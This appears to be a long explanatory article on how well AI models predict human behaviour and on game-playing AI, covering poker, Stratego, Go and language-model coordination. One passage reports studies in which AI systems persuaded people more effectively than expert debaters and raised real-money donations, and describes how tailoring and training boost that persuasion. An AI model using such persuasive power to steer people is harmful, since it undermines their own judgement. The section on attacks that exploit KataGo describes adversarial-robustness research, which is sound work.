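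In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they removed everything from the transcript except the choices, Centaur still beat the specialist models on two tasks. When they instead replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, it beat the specialist models on all four, although it did better with the original text. They concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions.

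The J test is weaker evidence than it looks, because Centaur is trained to predict what the participant will do. If the transcript shows someone pressing other keys after being told to press only J, the best prediction is that they will keep ignoring the instruction. The results from prompts stripped of everything but the choices are harder to explain this way. Live Science asked Binz's team about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no reply when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

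In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a broader version of these tests. They trained smaller models on the same data as Centaur, then removed different parts of the transcripts in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over random guessing. When the researchers also replaced the details of each trial with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than random guessing. So these models do depend on what participants saw and were told. But missing information alone should only reduce a model to guessing, so some of the loss probably came from the strangeness of the edited text.

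*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) applied Centaur to nine earlier studies in which people read computer code and, for example, worked out its output or rated its readability. Centaur matched people's responses more closely than Llama did. Its predictions also improved more with information about the task and relied less on earlier responses, the reverse of what a pure shortcut would produce.

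These tests suggest that Centaur relies heavily on past choices in some tasks but has also learned something about how people respond to what they are shown. Fine-tuning may not be the only way to achieve this. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) report that other language models came close to Centaur's fit on one standard learning task once they were told how the task was structured.

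### Smaller models

Centaur's size matters little for predicting behaviour in the experiments it was trained on. Oh and Gobet trained 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion weights. One with 0.6 billion predicted the behaviour of new participants slightly better than their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion (an average loss of 0.513 against 0.524). Training on more participants also brought smaller and smaller improvements. People are inconsistent, so the models may be close to the limit of how well anyone could predict behaviour in these experiments, but the training method could also be limiting their accuracy.

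On 18 experiments from outside the training data, model size mattered much more. The average loss of the eight main models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger ones did better. Only three of the 14 models beat an ordinary 14-billion-weight Qwen model with no training on human choices. A company with many records of one kind of decision could therefore use a small, cheap model for that decision, but it shouldn't expect the model to predict a new kind.

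### Prediction and explanation

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues argued in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that even perfect predictions might not tell psychologists how people think. They also argued that Centaur lacks basic human limits. In their tests, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a repost of a news report from Science.

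Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur's success with real data doesn't reveal why human memory works as it does. They write that no serious theory of memory allows memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur's training method would fit data showing this pattern as readily as real data. They call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition.

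Binz and colleagues would answer that a good predictor can help people find explanations, and their paper gives an example. Participants chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. A language model produced a rule in which people count the favourable ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule predicted choices better than the three existing theories but much worse than Centaur. In all the choices that only Centaur had predicted, the researchers found that people had picked the product with fewer favourable ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new rule that combined the number of favourable ratings with the experts' reliability was easy to understand and fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

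This partly answers the objection. Centaur explained nothing by itself, but the researchers used it to find out how much their rule was missing and where to look. The objection matters less for a delivery company, which can use a forecast without a theory of memory as long as its customers keep behaving as they did in the data.

### Why assistants make poorer stand-ins

Most people who want simulated participants prompt a commercial assistant rather than fine-tune a model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using a new collection of experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses.

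Base models, which have only learned to predict text, predicted people better in almost every comparison than versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images. The differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following and 0.14 for reasoning, but they are growing. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap between base and instruction-following versions rose from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, while the base models kept improving.

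The gap probably arises because developers reward correct answers, and people often give wrong ones. A base model is trained on a great deal of text in which people make ordinary mistakes, and further training removes some of those mistakes from its answers. The gap was among the largest on reasoning problems, which fits this account. Assistants also tend to answer more uniformly than people, but the researchers found that this could not fully explain the gap.

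Further training need not make a model worse at predicting people. Centaur, which was further trained on human choices, predicted people better than its base model on new tasks in the 2026 collection, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

### Interviewed people and digital twins

Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried an ambitious form of prompting in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 Americans, asking about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person. They call these simulated people generative agents.

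The interview-based agents matched about 69% of participants' answers, while the participants themselves matched 81% of their earlier answers when asked again two weeks later. The often-quoted figure of 85% is the first number divided by the second. On the same scale, agents that knew only facts such as age, sex and race scored about 71%, so the interviews clearly helped, but most of the score didn't depend on them. *The AI interviewer*, a later paper on automated interviews, somewhat overstates the finding when it says the agents reproduced people's answers nearly as reliably as the people themselves did.

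Researchers at Columbia University built what they call digital twins of about 2,000 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions on personality, abilities, opinions and economic choices. The team then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The twins were about 75% accurate, no better than simulated people given only demographic details. Across participants, the correlation between a twin's answer and the matching person's was about 0.2, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The detailed answers improved this correlation, but it was still low.

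If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means that a company using twins to guess which of two customers is keener on evening delivery would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Binz and colleagues' 2026 results are even more discouraging. Adding a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores to the prompt barely changed how well the models predicted individual choices, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. But the models already had the person's earlier choices in the same experiment, and a few of those probably predict the next one better than age does. Park's agents also had an easier task in one respect, because a two-hour conversation about someone's life is likely to touch on the subjects of a social survey but reveals little about how they would play a slot machine.

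### Good averages from poor individual predictions

Simulated people seem much more accurate when researchers need only averages. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects, such as how much a message changed support for a policy. They had GPT-4 play many different imaginary participants, with and without the message, and compared the average answers. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained, whose results it couldn't have memorised. The predicted effects were usually too large, an error that correlation doesn't measure.

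A model can predict a group's average accurately and still predict individuals poorly. Suppose 60 of 100 customers would choose evening delivery. One model predicts that 60 will, but picks the 60 at random. It gets the overall share exactly right, but on average it is right about only 52 customers, 36 who would choose evening delivery and 16 who would not. Another model predicts that everyone will choose it. That model is right about 60 customers but overestimates the share by 40 percentage points. The first model is better for planning how many evening vans to hire, even though it predicts fewer individual choices correctly.

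Predicting the effect of a change can be even easier. Suppose a 50p discount would raise the number from 60 to 70, and a model predicts a rise from 45 to 55. Both predicted numbers are 15 too low, but the model gets the discount's effect, an increase of 10, exactly right because the errors cancel.

Averaging shrinks errors that vary randomly from person to person. If the forecast for each customer is off by about 20 points at random, the average for 100 customers will be off by about 2. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the forecasts share. Every simulated customer runs on the same language model, so if that model overstates customers' preference for evening deliveries by five points, the average of a million simulated customers will still be five points too high. A company can discover this error only by asking some real customers.

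### Persuasion without detailed prediction

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A system might seem to need a good understanding of people to change their minds.

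This is strong evidence that AI systems can influence people, but weak evidence that they can predict what people will do. Suppose a delivery company texts 1,000 customers asking them to use a locker, and the text raises the number who do from 200 to 250. The company has changed 50 people's behaviour without knowing, before or after sending the text, which 50 they were. It can also improve the text without knowing this, by sending two versions to random halves of its customers and keeping the one that works better.

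In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring AI models' arguments to participants' personal details added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect on average. Training the models specifically to persuade, or telling them to fill their answers with facts and evidence, increased the effect considerably more.

A persuader can also learn a person's objections during the conversation, while a forecaster has to predict without them. If someone says she doesn't trust charities, the system can respond to that objection without having foreseen it. To test whether the most persuasive systems also predict people well, researchers could ask them before each conversation how likely the person is to donate, then compare those forecasts with whether the person donated.

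## Two players with opposed interests

Someone who can't predict another person's actions can sometimes choose a strategy that works whatever that person does. This is possible in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In mathematics, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions.

### Guarding two depots

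Suppose a delivery company keeps £3,000 of parcels in one depot overnight and £1,000 in another, and has one guard. A thief raids one depot each night. He takes everything in it if the guard is at the other depot, and nothing if she is at the one he raids. If she always guards the larger depot, he can take £1,000 a night from the smaller one.

The company can do better with a mixed strategy, which picks actions at random with set probabilities. If the guard spends a random three-quarters of nights at the larger depot, the thief averages £750 from either depot (a quarter of £3,000, or three-quarters of £1,000). The thief can guarantee himself the same average, wherever the guard is, by raiding the larger depot on a random quarter of nights and the smaller one on the rest.

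John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet in a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions. This is the minimax theorem:

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)]

Here x is the thief's mixed strategy, y is the company's, and u is the thief's average takings. The left side is the most he can guarantee himself on average, and the right side is the least the company can limit him to. Both sides equal £750, which is the value of the game, and the two strategies that achieve it form a Nash equilibrium.

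The exploitability of a strategy is how much more than the value of the game an opponent who knows the strategy could win on average. If the guard split her nights equally, the thief could average £1,500 by always raiding the larger depot, so her strategy's exploitability would be £750. Always guarding the larger depot has an exploitability of £250.

An equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game has an exploitability of zero, so the company doesn't need a behaviour model of the thief. If there are several equilibria, each player can follow any of them without knowing which one the other has chosen. The price game between the company and its rival has neither advantage. If each firm follows the equilibrium in which it alone cuts its price, both cut and each earns £300, less than either would earn if only one cut.

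An equilibrium strategy provides this guarantee but doesn't take full advantage of a weak opponent. If the thief always raided the smaller depot, the company would still lose an average of £750 a night under the equilibrium strategy, whereas a guard who noticed the habit could prevent the loss entirely.

### Regret matching

A linear program can solve the depot game exactly, but large games need methods that improve through repeated play. One of the simplest is regret matching. After each round, the player calculates each action's regret, which is how much more it would have earned than the action taken, and adds it to that action's total from earlier rounds. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret, treating negative totals as zero.

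In rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose a player picks rock and loses to paper. Rock has a regret of 0 because the player chose it. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. The regrets total 3, so the player's next strategy is to pick rock with probability 0, paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The table continues for another round, in which the player picks scissors and the opponent picks rock.

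| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regret from round 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy for round 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Regret from round 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total regret | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Strategy for round 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The players' strategies may never settle from one round to the next, because each player keeps reacting to the other. But if both use regret matching, their average strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium, which in this game means playing each action a third of the time. In the worst case, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

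Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, extends this method to games with many moves and hidden information. A poker player can't see her opponent's cards, so she has to act the same way in all situations that look the same to her. CFR runs a separate regret matcher for each group of such situations. It multiplies each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to that group if the player tried to reach it. If calling a bet would earn 2 chips more than the current strategy, and that probability is 10%, the regret for calling rises by 0.2.

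The weight leaves out the player's own probability of getting there. Otherwise, a player who had stopped entering a situation would never learn that better play had made it worth entering. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues, who introduced CFR in 2007, proved that reducing these separate regrets also reduces the regret for the whole game. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy therefore approaches an equilibrium.

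### Why poker programs could not look ahead like chess programs

A chess program can search a few moves ahead and estimate the value of each position it reaches, because the value doesn't depend on how the players got there. Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a small game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* to show that the value does depend on this when players have hidden information.

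Ann tosses a coin and looks at it, but Bob can't see it. She can sell the coin, which earns her 50 cents on average if it landed heads and costs her 50 cents if it landed tails. Or she can play on, and Bob guesses how it landed. If he is right, she pays him a dollar, and if he is wrong, he pays her a dollar.

If Bob always guesses tails, Ann plays on with heads and sells with tails, gaining 25 cents on average. If he always guesses heads, she gains 75 cents on average. His best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time, which reduces her average gain to zero. But if selling tails earned 50 cents and selling heads cost 50 cents, he should guess heads 75% of the time. The guessing is the same in both cases, so a program cannot find Bob's best strategy without also considering what Ann could have earned by selling.

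For this reason, early poker programs usually worked out a strategy for the whole game in advance. That was possible for two-player limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and was essentially solved by researchers in 2015. No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so programs solved a simplified version with about 10¹⁴ by treating similar hands and bets as identical. One of these programs, Claudico, lost clearly to professionals in 2015.

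### DeepStack and Libratus

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the program of that name as the first to look ahead in poker with a sound theoretical basis. Before each decision, the program runs CFR on only the next part of the hand. To avoid the problem in Ann and Bob's game, it keeps two lists. One gives the probability that DeepStack would hold each possible hand, given its play so far, and the other gives an estimate of what the opponent could earn with each possible hand. Where the search stops, a neural network estimates the value of every hand for both players. The team trained the main networks on 11 million random poker situations.

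DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in late 2016 and won by 0.492 big blinds per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets, and professionals consider a margin of 0.05 sizable. Eleven players completed the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. However, *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) points out that these were not elite professionals and that DeepStack never beat the best earlier programs.

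In January 2017, Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading specialists by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. Its margin was smaller than DeepStack's, but its opponents were much stronger. Libratus used a strategy computed in advance for the first half of each hand, then calculated a more detailed one as play continued. Earlier programs had rounded an unexpected bet to the nearest size they had prepared for, while Libratus could calculate a response to the exact amount. It also made bets much larger than the pot, which, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), were not part of top-level play at the time.

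Moravčík and colleagues also tested exploitability, using a simple program that knew its opponent's strategy and looked for profitable replies. The program could win more than three big blinds per hand from each of three earlier programs, although a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. It found no way to profit from DeepStack, but a better program might.

### Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The ranks of two pieces become known only when they fight. There are over 10³³ arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em, so a program can't list a value for each arrangement as DeepStack does for each hand.

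DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned Stratego from about 5.5 billion simulated games, according to The Decoder, and used essentially no search during play. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the former world champion Vincent de Boer said that after playing DeepNash, he was not surprised that it ranked in the site's top three. The best human players were still stronger.

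*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a system that changed this. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. At the 2025 World Championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Its training cost a few thousand dollars and used about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash's.

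Ataraxos learns by playing against itself. In games with hidden information, this can make strategies cycle, as when two rock-paper-scissors players each switch to whatever beats the other's last choice. CFR avoids this by averaging over all rounds. Ataraxos instead limits how far each update can change its policy and pulls the policy towards random play. It weakens the pull and shrinks the updates as training continues. If the pull weakens too quickly, the policy becomes predictable and often easy to exploit.

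A second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this network, plays out each candidate move up to 40 turns ahead, and averages the results. It then adjusts its policy for that one decision as if the results had come from training, and picks a move at random using the adjusted policy's probabilities. This takes just over a second per move.

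Niemeijer could study Ataraxos between games over three weeks, while it did not adapt to him, so the result is unlikely to depend on surprise. Sokota and colleagues conclude that practical AI is now within reach for many strategic problems with fast, accurate simulators. The delivery company would struggle to build such a simulator even for its depots, because it doesn't know what else the thief could do or what he would gain from it.

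### Generals.io and language models

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) uses an even simpler method for an online war game. Players in Generals.io build armies on a grid, see only the squares near their own territory, and win by capturing the opponent's base. The system played only against its current self and received a reward only for winning or losing. An untrained player almost never finds a distant base, so training began with the bases two to six steps apart and increased the distance as the system improved.

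After a week of training on four processors, the system beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Turns last half a second, so some of its advantage may come from speed rather than better strategy.

General-purpose language models can also play small betting games well. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) ran 40,412 matches between 12 models on 50 new card games, generated so that the models could not have memorised strategies for them. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average winnings, though its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error. In 27 games that the researchers could solve exactly, the leading models did as well as equilibrium play, while weaker models lost to it.

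A player can break even against an equilibrium strategy and still be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always picks rock breaks even on average against an opponent who plays each action a third of the time, but loses every round to an opponent who always picks paper.

### Beating KataGo

KataGo, a Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, is far stronger than any professional in ordinary play. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that beat it in over 97% of games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker is not good at Go in general. It lets KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until it is too late to save it.

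Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer. It also works on other leading Go programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the research.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of its training games from hand-made positions containing such rings. For the second, the researchers trained an attacker and KataGo in turn for nine rounds. Each repaired version could usually beat the attacks it had trained against, given enough search, but new attackers still succeeded. In the table, simulations are the search steps KataGo used for each move. KataGo needs only about 64 to play better than people.

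| Repair | New attack | Simulations | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

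More search helps KataGo resist attacks. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the December 2023 ring attack won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. But the separately trained attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing used to train its target.

The third repair was to change the type of neural network. Most Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and this might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake.

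The attackers could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo and query its network during the game. A human champion might also have weaknesses that could be found this way, but nobody can play millions of games against an unchanging copy of her. This makes the comparison with people less one-sided, but KataGo still made mistakes that amateurs can easily learn to avoid.

"Superhuman" therefore describes KataGo's results against people who play normally, not how hard it is to exploit. Matches against people also can't rule out that Ataraxos and the Generals.io system have weaknesses that only a specially trained opponent would find. The minimax theorem guarantees that a strategy with no such weakness exists for each of the three games, but nobody has found one so far. The KataGo tests end in May 2024, and later versions may be harder to beat.

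### Language models that improve the algorithms

In small games, a program can calculate exploitability exactly, which gives an automatic score for any new solving method. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used this score to guide DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. They started with a standard version of CFR and let a language model rewrite how the algorithm adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. AlphaEvolve tested each version on four small games, including simplified forms of poker.

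The best version had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games in a comparison with leading human designs. It leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average so that poor early strategies don't affect the result. It also discards negative regrets almost at once, so an action that did badly early can quickly come back into use. Its updates use predictions of how the regrets will change.

Some of the other code helped mainly on the four games used in the search. When Li and colleagues kept only those three ideas, exploitability was typically about six times higher on those four games but about a quarter lower on the other 14. Even the 500-round delay may help partly because every run lasted 1,000 rounds.

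Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, tried to find a search method that could play many games from their rules. Good knowledge of one game can make a poor search method look strong, so their system developed search methods and game knowledge separately. It compared each new method with a standard search that had the same knowledge of the game, and scored the new method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If the standard search averages 0.6 points out of a possible 1 and the new one averages 0.8, the new one scores 0.5.

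The researchers tested the resulting methods on more than 400 games against 15 established search algorithms. The methods consistently ranked near the top, and one came first in all four groups of tests. The researchers had picked it as the most consistent of several independent runs, so a single new run would probably do worse. The rankings also come from matches against other search programs, and the KataGo attacks show that a program can win nearly all such matches and still be easy to exploit.

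## Games with many players and mixed interests

The minimax guarantee covers only two players whose interests are exactly opposed, but most companies have several rivals and share some interests with them.

### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, two hunters each decide, without consulting the other, whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them and is worth 4 to each. Either can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3.

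| Your payoff | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| You hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

If both hunt stag or both hunt hare, neither gains by switching alone. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, meaning ones in which nobody chooses at random. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p expects 4p from stag and 3 from hare. She is indifferent when p is 75% and should hunt stag only if p is higher.

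A computer can find both equilibria at once, but the hunter still doesn't know which one the other player has in mind. Economists call this the equilibrium selection problem. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two rules for it, which give different answers here. Payoff dominance selects stag because both hunters do better. Risk dominance selects hare because a hunter who gives the other's choices equal odds expects only 2 from stag, compared with 3 from hare. Unlike the guard at the depots, the hunter needs a model of the other player's behaviour. She can guarantee herself 3 without one by choosing hare, but if both hunters do this, each gets 1 less than if both had chosen stag.

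With more players, the safe choice becomes harder to avoid. If catching the stag takes six hunters, and the other five each join independently with the same probability, joining is worthwhile only if that probability is over 94%.

Adding a third player also removes the minimax guarantee, even when gains and losses cancel out. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them £1. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses at random and breaks even on average. But if two players secretly toss a coin and both show the result, the third loses £1 a round on average, whatever she shows.

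### PPAD-completeness

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and actions has at least one equilibrium, but his proof gives no fast way to find one. In work from 2005 and 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding one is PPAD-complete for games with several players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then showed that this is true even for two-player games, if they aren't zero-sum.

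PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution certainly exists but may be hard to find. The solution is like the end of a road in a vast one-way network, where each junction has at most one road in and one road out. You start at a junction with a road out but none in. The road must end somewhere, because the network is finite and looping back would require some junction to have two roads in. But the road may pass through more junctions than any computer could visit, and you have only a short program that names the neighbours of any junction you ask about.

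"Complete" means that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the class, so a fast method that worked for every game would also solve every other problem in the class quickly. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. The result concerns the worst case, so there may still be fast methods for particular kinds of game. Selecting among equilibria is a separate problem, because a hunter who could find them all still wouldn't know what the other hunter would do.

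A correlated equilibrium is easier to find. It uses a shared signal, such as a traffic light, that each player does best to follow if the others do. In the delivery company's price game, a mediator could toss a coin each day to decide which firm cuts its price. The firm told to cut earns £600 instead of £500, and the one told to stay at £5 earns £350 instead of £300, so neither gains by disobeying. Each averages £475 a day, more than the £400 each averages in the equilibrium where both choose at random. A linear program can find a correlated equilibrium quickly from a full table of payoffs, but the players need a signal they all trust.

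### Six-player poker

In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm showed that their program, Pluribus, could beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, although its method had no theoretical guarantee of success. Pluribus first trained for eight days on one 64-core server, playing copies of itself using a form of CFR. During a real hand, it searched a few moves ahead. Where the search stopped, it assumed each player could choose among four ways of continuing: the strategy from training, or versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. Pluribus therefore did not rely on its opponents following one fixed plan.

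Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker against five professionals at a time and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The standard error was 25 thousandths, so the size of its advantage is quite uncertain. In another test, two professionals each played alone against five copies of Pluribus that could not collude. The copies won by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands in total.

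No one has proved that CFR reaches an equilibrium with six players, and the coin game shows that an equilibrium might not be safe even if it did. These problems probably matter less in poker than in other games, because the rules forbid players to help one another and folding soon leaves only two players in many hands. Pluribus is therefore good evidence about competition among several players, but not about forming alliances or working together.

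### Partners who have never practised together

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to play the cards in order. Programs that train with copies of themselves score about 24 out of 25, partly by inventing private conventions, so that a hint about red might mean "play your newest card". In 2020, when Hengyuan Hu and colleagues paired one such program with versions of itself from separate training runs, the average score fell to about 2.5.

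A game with ten levers shows why programs trained separately can fail to coordinate. Two players each win 1 point if they pick the same one of nine identical levers, or 0.9 points if both pick the tenth. A program that trains with its own copy settles on one of the nine, but two programs trained separately will match only about 11% of the time. A method called other-play shuffles the identical levers for one partner during training, so the program learns to pick the tenth. Combined with an extra training task, other-play raised the score with separately trained partners in the card game Hanabi to about 22.

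People who play with a program haven't been trained by the same method as the program. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) therefore tests programs with simulated human partners, which were built from more than 100,000 games between people. It also gives developers 3,079 human games to learn from.

Language models could use common sense to guess what an unfamiliar partner will do. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which. The team gains 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can pay 5 to let Bob see the animal, or signal for free with a light, but neither player has been told which animal the light stands for. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward. When Bob guesses, using the light is better than paying to show him the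 animal only if he has more than a 75% chance of reading the signal correctly, the same threshold as in the stag hunt.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer one meaning for the light, then turned it on for a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the light naturally meant a dog. GPT-5.2 was more careful as Alice and paid to reveal the animal about 75% of the time. But when the researchers said its partner was a copy of itself, it paid only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light.

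More capable models were not reliably better. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights nearly always paid to reveal the animal, while one with about a trillion always turned the light on. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 paid more often when they reasoned longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol paid far less often than GPT-5.2.

Giving all the models a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led them to pay consistently. The same instruction made results worse in other games, where partners had time to develop a convention but the models kept choosing the safe option.

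Language models can also disagree in new ways because they use words. In another test, the models wrote programs to choose between a lever with a slightly higher reward (1.01) and one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the higher reward. Either rule works well if both partners use it.

### Recalling a game or working it out

A model may play a famous game well because its training data included the solution. Researchers have tried to separate recall from reasoning by changing the games, removing their names or inventing new games.

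Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 types of two-choice game against one another for ten rounds each. The models did well in games that rewarded self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player always earns more by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. After a partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even when the partner went back to cooperating. It did resume cooperating when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Refusing to cooperate again was harsh but not necessarily bad play, because defecting throughout is the equilibrium when the last round is known.

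GPT-4 did worse in the "battle of the sexes", in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. People often take turns, but GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated. Akata and colleagues found that it could predict the partner's choices but didn't act on its predictions. It coordinated better when they asked it to state a prediction before choosing. The 2025 version of their study added human players, who also coordinated better with GPT-4 when it predicted their choices first.

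In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), Nie, Luo and colleagues gave a Qwen model with 9 billion weights random zero-sum games as tables of numbers, without familiar names, and asked for both players' equilibrium strategies. An answer counted as correct if the players could gain, on average, less than 10% of the range of payoffs by changing strategy. The model handled textbook games perfectly. Counting the best of four attempts, it succeeded on 34% of the random games with two actions per player and 2% of those with five. The simple rule of choosing the action with the best worst case succeeded on 72% and 28%, respectively.

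Putting three solved examples in the prompt reduced the model's success on the smallest games to 10%. Training it on solved games with two or three actions worked much better, and raised its success on games with five actions to 61%. The method it learned therefore carried over to larger games, though it still failed on nearly all games with 12 actions.

These results come from a small model that had to answer in a strict format. Larger models can evidently work out unfamiliar games. In the invented card games that Shadarevian and colleagues solved exactly, GPT-6 Astra chose a best reply to equilibrium play in 99.1% of its decisions, though it may have applied general knowledge of poker.

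Understanding a game and working out an opponent's strategy are different skills. Shadarevian and colleagues also had models play against fixed programs, sometimes with the program's strategy written in the rules. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best, GPT-5.4 scored about 1 when it could read the strategy and 0.81 when it couldn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from about 1 to 0.71. Models that wrote more about the opponent in their reasoning did not win more in the games where the opponent mattered most, whereas planning ahead helped in games that called for it. But each match was a single deal, with no memory of earlier ones, so the models had little chance to learn an opponent's habits.

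Some tests of strategic reasoning have scored moves that the models never made. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier study of 1,855 games between seven models. They had limited the length of each response, and when a model used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, the software filled in a move. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it filled in defections for 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. In an auction, it filled in the equilibrium bid, so a model that returned nothing appeared to play perfectly.

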